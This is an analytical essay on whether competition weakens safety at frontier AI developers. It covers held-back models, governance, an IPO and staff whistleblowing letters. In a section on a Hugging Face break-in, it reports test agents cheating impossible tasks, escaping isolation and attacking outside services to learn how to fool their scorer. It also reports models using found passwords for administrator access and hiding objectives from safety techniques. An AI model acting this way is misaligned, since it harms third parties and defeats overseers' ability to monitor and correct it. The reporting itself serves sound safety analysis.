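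Several companies can also use this reasoning at once. If five developers' models together create a 4% chance of disaster, and any four would create a 3.8% chance, each developer can truthfully say that holding back alone would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, even though the whole risk would disappear if all five held back. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits this, because the least careful company can never meet it. But developers know little about each other's safeguards, as Karnofsky admits is true of Anthropic, so most of them could sincerely believe that another company is less careful.

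Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. So a rival did step in, although it says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. But within days Anthropic was at the top of Apple's download charts, so refusing also won it customers. The dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, whereas a pause in training would last longer and might well lose a developer far more business.

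A developer's restraint can also spread to its rivals. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Counting only the risk from the developer's own model, as the argument does, leaves out this effect. But companies could adopt those measures without giving up much, and they might not copy one that stopped them from training new models. Williams and Freund worry that other companies could now cite Anthropic's revision as a reason to weaken their own promises.

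The remaining claim is that the developer would use its influence well. Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation, and it has since called for a way for developers to pause together. Williams and Freund nevertheless think its efforts to obtain stronger rules fall short of what its own reasoning implies. Tegmark goes further, telling Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He argues that the race might not have escalated if the companies had turned their voluntary promises into law. A law that bound every serious competitor would undermine the argument's first premise, because the careless rival could no longer lawfully release its model.

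## Models held back and training halted

Competition does not always push developers to release models as early as they can. Anthropic has twice held back a finished model while rivals were building similar ones, in 2022 and in 2026, and OpenAI halted part of its training in summer 2026. Each decision involved some sacrifice for the company, although each also had business advantages.

### The first Claude model

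Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, knew a release could bring fame and fortune but feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic chose to keep testing the model internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after that decision. Claude launched in March 2023, according to NDTV, so the delay lasted a little over six months.

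Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei's later explanation of why the wait ended. He said another company's chatbot release had already started the arms race, so Anthropic could release its own chatbot, "but probably the world gained a few months".

Most of the evidence for this story comes from Anthropic, which gains credit from it. But Anthropic stated its motive in *Core Views* soon after it began deploying Claude, years before Amodei described it. It wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress and had waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

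Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei could hardly have known that in summer 2022, because nobody had yet seen how popular a chatbot could be, so the case is weaker evidence that a company will knowingly give up billions. The decision also presumably helped Anthropic recruit people who worked on AI safety, many of whom took it as a sign that the company put safety above money. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic was betting that "a safer technology makes more money".

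This restraint had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If so, Anthropic gave up the restraint after it had begun competing for customers.

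### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not put it on general sale. According to Axios, the model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of them undetected for nearly two decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

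Eleven outside partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. They included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a competitor of Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. This was meant to give defenders a head start. For example, if a software maker needs three weeks to fix a flaw and everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers may have three weeks to use the flaw. A software maker that gets the model nine weeks early can finish the repair before most attackers start looking.

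Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview but hoped to offer models of the same class later, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. It did so nine weeks later, on 9 June, when it launched Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and remained restricted (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Both ran on the same underlying model. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, a safeguard passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete it. Anthropic expected the safeguard to catch some harmless requests too, and called the settings "deliberately more conservative".

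Nine weeks is short for a model that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards could make safe for the public. The new safeguards may have solved the problem quickly, or the company may have accepted more risk to start selling. Anthropic had said from the beginning that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and it tested Fable 5 internally and with outsiders. Nobody has linked the June date to a rival's launch.

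Restricting the model also made some commercial sense. Once partners had used their share of $100 million in free credits, they paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it wrote. The announcement advertised Anthropic's technical lead to some of the world's largest software buyers. Limited access made it harder for competitors to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers. Anthropic evidently cared about such copying, because Fable 5 diverts requests that look like attempts at it. Still, the company went without general sales of its best model for two months, and it could have had most of the publicity without restricting access.

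OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for its own models with strong hacking skills, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, companies and government partners. It may have copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion independently. Either way, Anthropic's main competitor did not respond by offering everyone an unrestricted model.

### The withdrawal the government forced

Axios reports that Mythos also prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

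Those nineteen days aren't evidence either way about Anthropic's willingness to hold back, since the company had just judged Fable 5 safe enough to sell. Counting April's restriction and June's withdrawal as one long delay would exaggerate the company's caution. Lawfare also describes a less clear case, in which OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company may agree to such a request out of caution, or because it expects an order if it refuses.

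### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests used agents, programs in which a model works through a task with little human direction. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days.

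The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI (2026) added, in its first disclosure on 21 July and in later updates, that its models had also got into four accounts on other online services. The models then gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself, though the company says its customers' data was unaffected.

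OpenAI at first thought the agents had been trying to steal the test's answers. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a different conclusion in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, and the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

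METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but METR noted where this affected its conclusions. The findings explain why the agents attacked but not why OpenAI failed to stop them, because the agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of the company's safeguards out of scope (Greenblatt, 2026).

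### Whether competition was to blame

OpenAI has given the best account of the missing safeguards. It had switched off some protections to find out what the models could do without them. This is a sensible way to measure a danger, but it makes monitoring the test more important. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

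In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that finding was, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

A company without rivals could have made the same mistakes as OpenAI. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and it misjudged which work that was. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no launch date to meet.

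Rivalry might still have made them more likely. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and that the controls it introduced after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity". A developer that fears falling behind has more reason to avoid such measures.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, comes closest to alleging that this happened. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta blaming a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

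Such a culture could come from ordinary revenue pressure as well as from competition. Bonta relies mainly on the Unfair Competition Law, which, despite its name, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices whether or not they involve competitors. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and wants the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make the company give up any resulting profits. Xinhua reports that he alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These allegations, like those in the families' lawsuits over GPT-4o, are made on information and belief.

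In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, also mentions security incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and attributes Meta's to an outside tester's configuration mistake. One would expect similar failures at several companies if they were all racing, but also if they had all underestimated what their models could do.

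### OpenAI's pause

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then allowed some of it to resume under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Customers kept access to existing models, and smaller training runs and product work continued.

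*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Altman said the breach had forced the pause, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

Its other reason was Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework then required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold. The rollout began two days later,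 less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the safeguards delayed the launch.

The Astra slowdown is good evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a developer does, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI paused without an agreement that its rivals would pause too. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to "start building tools" for coordinating such pauses between companies and countries.

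OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays" but has given no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue at its November rate, but the estimate excludes the cost of delayed research, which could be much larger.

The company also had strong selfish reasons to stop. The agents had taken control of part of the company's own research infrastructure, and any business would shut down a system in that state for repairs. A second attack could have brought more lawsuits and stricter laws, and members of Congress were already promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

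### A lead, a visible danger and a short delay

| Case | Position relative to rivals | Danger | Length of delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Ahead of the public state of the art | A feared race; no accident yet | Just over six months | A rival's launch |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Ahead on all benchmarks, by Anthropic's account | Thousands of flaws already found | Nine weeks | New safeguards |
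| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Unclear | An actual break-in | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | New security and monitoring |

Both of Anthropic's delays fit the race models' finding that a developer with a lead loses less by taking precautions. In 2022 the company stopped waiting once its lead was gone. But two cases from one company can't establish a pattern, and Anthropic's leaders may be more cautious than others.

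The two delays in 2026 followed dangers that were easy to demonstrate. A software maker can confirm that a flaw exists, and Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in. Managers can defend such a delay to investors far more easily than one based on a forecast. In 2022 Amodei had only a forecast, but his company was small and had no established product to protect.

The developer kept competing in all three cases. Anthropic went on studying Claude and selling Mythos to selected organisations, and OpenAI went on serving its customers. These cases refute the claim that rivalry makes restraint impossible. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that rivalry makes restraint rarer or shorter, because companies publicise the models they hold back and have little reason to announce when they considered waiting but decided against it.

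A better test would be a developer that was behind its rivals and held back for a year over a danger nobody outside the company could see. The employees who signed the staff statement after the Hugging Face incident thought competition made it too damaging for any lab to slow down alone. OpenAI did slow down alone, but only for two weeks, and a lab can recover from that much more easily than from a year's delay.

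## Profit and caution inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety researchers compete with other teams at their company for chips. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next product or serve paying customers, so safety work costs the company money even when nobody proposes skipping a test.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution yet, and promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", a pledge that Fortune (2024) quotes. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

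The pledge was less generous than it sounds because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company had 400 a year later, a team with 20 units would have 5% of the total. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 units over four years, the team would have about 1%.

Half a dozen sources familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that the team never got even this. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* says TechCrunch also reported that the shortage kept the team from doing its job properly.

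Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, the day after the launch of GPT-4o, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely.

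Leike went to Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, joined him there that August. But Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Both men could be right if OpenAI gave alignment researchers more resources after Leike's complaint, or if Schulman's projects needed fewer chips.

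If Fortune's sources are correct, OpenAI broke a specific promise about safety. Their account is weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because Leike blamed the company's focus on products and didn't mention rivals. The missing chips also didn't make any particular release unsafe, because the team was studying systems that didn't exist yet.

### Shares and silence

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that rises and falls with its value. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which they had already worked long enough to own outright. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the policy, according to The Information.

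Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing put at risk equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but people deciding whether to speak out could not know that it never would.

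Ordinary share ownership also affects what people say, though less strongly. For example, a safety researcher with $800,000 in vested shares might think a launch should wait three months. Waiting would lose customers to a rival and cut the share price by 10%, while launching now would carry a 1% chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless. Her expected loss would be $80,000 from waiting and $8,000 from launching. She would be financially better off launching unless the chance of an accident were above 10%, which is far more danger than the public would accept from most products.

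She has only limited influence over the decision, though. If her objection makes the delay five percentage points more likely, her expected loss from a lower share price is $4,000. Under OpenAI's old agreements, criticising the company after leaving could have cost her the whole $800,000, even if nobody listened. The share price matters more to a senior manager, who may own more shares and can order the delay.

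Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said that this conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not hold former employees to them. The clauses came with severance pay, so they did not threaten shares that people had already earned. Current and former staff of several companies objected to such restrictions in the Right to Warn letter of June 2024.

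OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps. Before these changes, silence from a former employee of either company was weak evidence that they were content.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's managers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary under the non-profit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap was a little like the windfall clause in the race models because it reduced the private reward for winning, but it would have taken effect only after enormous profits.

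The non-profit's board used its power once, on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman. But the board had also explained the firing badly, and many employees were loyal to Altman, so it's hard to say how much the money influenced them.

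An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so we can't infer from the episode what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model. The episode does show that the legal right to remove a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can leave together.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that strengthened the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, Stokel-Walker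 reports.

This is a real power to say no. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the memorandum protects the public better than earlier proposals did. But she worries that many people sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

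The Foundation itself could also lose a lot from a delay. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth $260 billion, and a delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the Foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on charity. Even a director who doesn't care about personal wealth might be reluctant to give that up.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

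The trust's power comes from a special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. Anthropic describes them in its registration statement:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
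| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust can fill four of the seven board seats. The co-founders' 50.1% controls the election of the other three directors and most other shareholder votes. Public investors can therefore complain about a delayed model or sell their shares, but they can't vote out the people who delayed it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the same arrangement concentrates authority over AI safety in a small group. Investors also can't stop the founders if they want to hurry.

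It is less clear whether the trust could stop them. It has no general veto over releases, so it would have to persuade or replace the directors it elected, and the board would then have to overrule or dismiss the managers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to leave a dangerous release to the board. The trust does have to approve some Risk Reports under the company's safety policy. It also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements just before the listing.

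In early October 2026 the trust didn't have a majority on the board. One of its four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. If they had split along those lines over a release, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

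The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz. That weakens the reason for having disinterested trustees, because employees have money at stake. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them leave, and regards the trust as a good governance body but not as an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

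Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation mainly gives its directors permission to be careful. They can defend an expensive delay in court by arguing that they were balancing profit against the public interest. But nobody can easily force them to delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a person harmed by a model can't sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less.

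Only three for-profit companies have let guardians of a mission override investors, according to a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, summarised in Fortune (2026). The three are Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose arrangement ended in an open fight with its parent company, Unilever.

### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the basic offering (Anthropic, 2026), so almost all the money went to the company. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million shares under an option. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, including money from a private sale to business partners.

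That money should reduce the pressure to rush for a while. It and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the sale would cover the coming year's $70 billion of computing commitments more than three times, even without any revenue. A three-month delay wouldn't bankrupt the company. But the $900 billion it has promised to spend over the longer term makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly.

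Some of Anthropic's financing also rewards speed directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, will lend Anthropic money for its chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. The founders' votes, which protect them from shareholders, do not protect them from a lender. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, interest would add about $315 million to the debt each month, whether or not the company had a new model to sell.

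A stock market listing adds another kind of pressure, because everyone can see within minutes how investors react to a delayed model. At a private company, a delay affects the value of employees' shares only when someone next buys some. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to push up the share price, but they still have a reason to want the shares they give away to be valuable.

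In September, as its IPO approached, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. The story is fairly direct evidence that a rival's launch influenced Anthropic's thinking about timing, but nothing in it suggests that anyone shortened a test.

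### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 70,000 words on risks, while Meta's contains fewer than 16,000 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also discloses that four of its models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

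Nolan reports that Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Such a decline would make Anthropic more likely to miss a danger even if it spends as much time on testing as before.

Anthropic also tells investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and hurt its revenue, and that its duty to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It gives the example of delaying pre-training of a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the weights. Few outsiders would have noticed if it had started on time, so the delay wasn't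 for show. But it also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because stolen weights would give a competitor the company's most valuable property.

The State of AI argues that warnings like these carry more weight than a chief executive's essay because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But liability also encourages exaggeration. An investor can sue over a risk the company left out but will rarely sue over one it described too gloomily, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. The passages show that Anthropic considers a conflict between profit and caution possible, but not that it has already put profit first.

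Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic erred in the other direction, by playing down both the danger and how much it would give up to avoid it. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. If Anthropic's leaders believe that, competition is pushing them towards work that they say could advance faster than their safety measures.

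### Those who leave and those who stay

Several more researchers have left with public warnings since the departures of 2024. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had recently left OpenAI, said the pace of development terrified him. He argued that the race pushes even a lab that wants to be responsible to go faster. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there to act on their values under pressure. He named no particular decision, and he also wanted to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, objected to the effects of ordinary revenue pressure. She feared that the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT would tempt it to exploit what users confide to the chatbot.

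Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, made the clearest link to competition. The State of AI reports that Coxon joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety, resigned the same year, and told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This account is more useful than a general complaint about greed because it separates what people at Anthropic want from what they can do under competition, though it is one person's impression after less than a year there.

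Other insiders have described OpenAI more favourably. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025 after about a year, wrote that safety was "more of a thing" there than outsiders might guess, and that many people worked on it. He said they focused more on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons than on AI systems that might seek power. This partly explains why his account differs from Leike's, since the Superalignment team was working on the risk of power-seeking AI. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that business pressure would not set the pace of Anthropic's work, according to EconoTimes. Although he has an obvious interest in saying so, he also has enough votes to keep that promise.

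Counting resignations won't settle who is right, because the people who object most are the most likely to leave. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, and 40 of them think it is moving too fast. In one year, 10 of those 40 leave, along with 3 of the other 60. A journalist who interviews everyone who left will find that 77% were worried, while a survey of those who stayed will find 34%. Both figures differ from the original 40%, and the gap between them doesn't show whether management became more or less careful that year.

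Employees' views are even harder to judge from departures because some worried employees stay. They may think they can do more good inside the company, or be waiting for shares to vest. Contented researchers also leave, for better pay or to start a company, and they rarely publish a letter explaining why.

People who leave often join a competitor. If the 10 worried researchers all joined a rival where 50 of the 100 safety staff were already worried, the worried share there would rise from 50% to about 55%. Worry would appear to have fallen at the first company and risen at the second, although nobody had changed their mind.

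## Staff letters of 2024 and the laws that followed

On 4 June 2024, three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter about the obstacles to warning the public. TIME reported that eleven of them had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

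They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. not to forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

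None of these is a request for a law. But the signatories wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special forms of corporate governance would not solve this. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Most of the signatories probably wanted more government oversight, but the letter doesn't show what kind, and eight of the thirteen had already left their companies.

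The signatories also explained that existing whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. For example, an engineer who found in 2024 that her company had skipped a test promised in its safety framework might have had no offence to report, because the promise was voluntary.

### What SB 1047 required

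California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, gave AI staff a specific proposal to support or oppose. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever the developer was based.

The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan before training such a model. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would also have required an outside audit every year from 2026 and barred developers from punishing employees who reported dangers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed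 by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

These duties would have applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so none could lawfully have gotten ahead of the others by skipping the assessment. But the bill set no minimum length for the tests, so two companies racing to launch first could both have finished theirs in a week.

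Wiener softened the bill on 15 August after comments from the industry. He dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

### Who signed the staff letter

On 9 September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counts around 120 of them. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 and quotes a San Francisco Standard count of those whose employers opposed the bill. The companies' positions in the table come from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California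 AI bill* (2024).

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Current employees who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind) | Opposed | 19 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Not counted, but they include co-founder Chris Olah and Jan Leike |
| xAI | Cautious support from its owner, Elon Musk | Not counted, but they include Rob Keele, its head of legal |

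At least 40 signatories were therefore current employees. The remaining 70 or so were other Anthropic and xAI staff, former employees and anonymous signatories, but neither article gives a number for each group. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among its supporters without mentioning that some no longer worked there.

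OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and grew quickly afterwards, so its 15 known signatories were less than 2% of its staff. The shares at Google DeepMind and Meta were probably smaller. Anonymous signatories might raise these shares a little.

The share of safety staff who signed is unknown, because the companies didn't publish how many they had and the count doesn't separate signatories by job. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff and all 15 signatories were among them, the share would be 15%. A researcher at one of the labs told The Nation (2024) that colleagues who worked on safety seemed broadly supportive of the bill. This is one person's impression, but it is about safety staff specifically.

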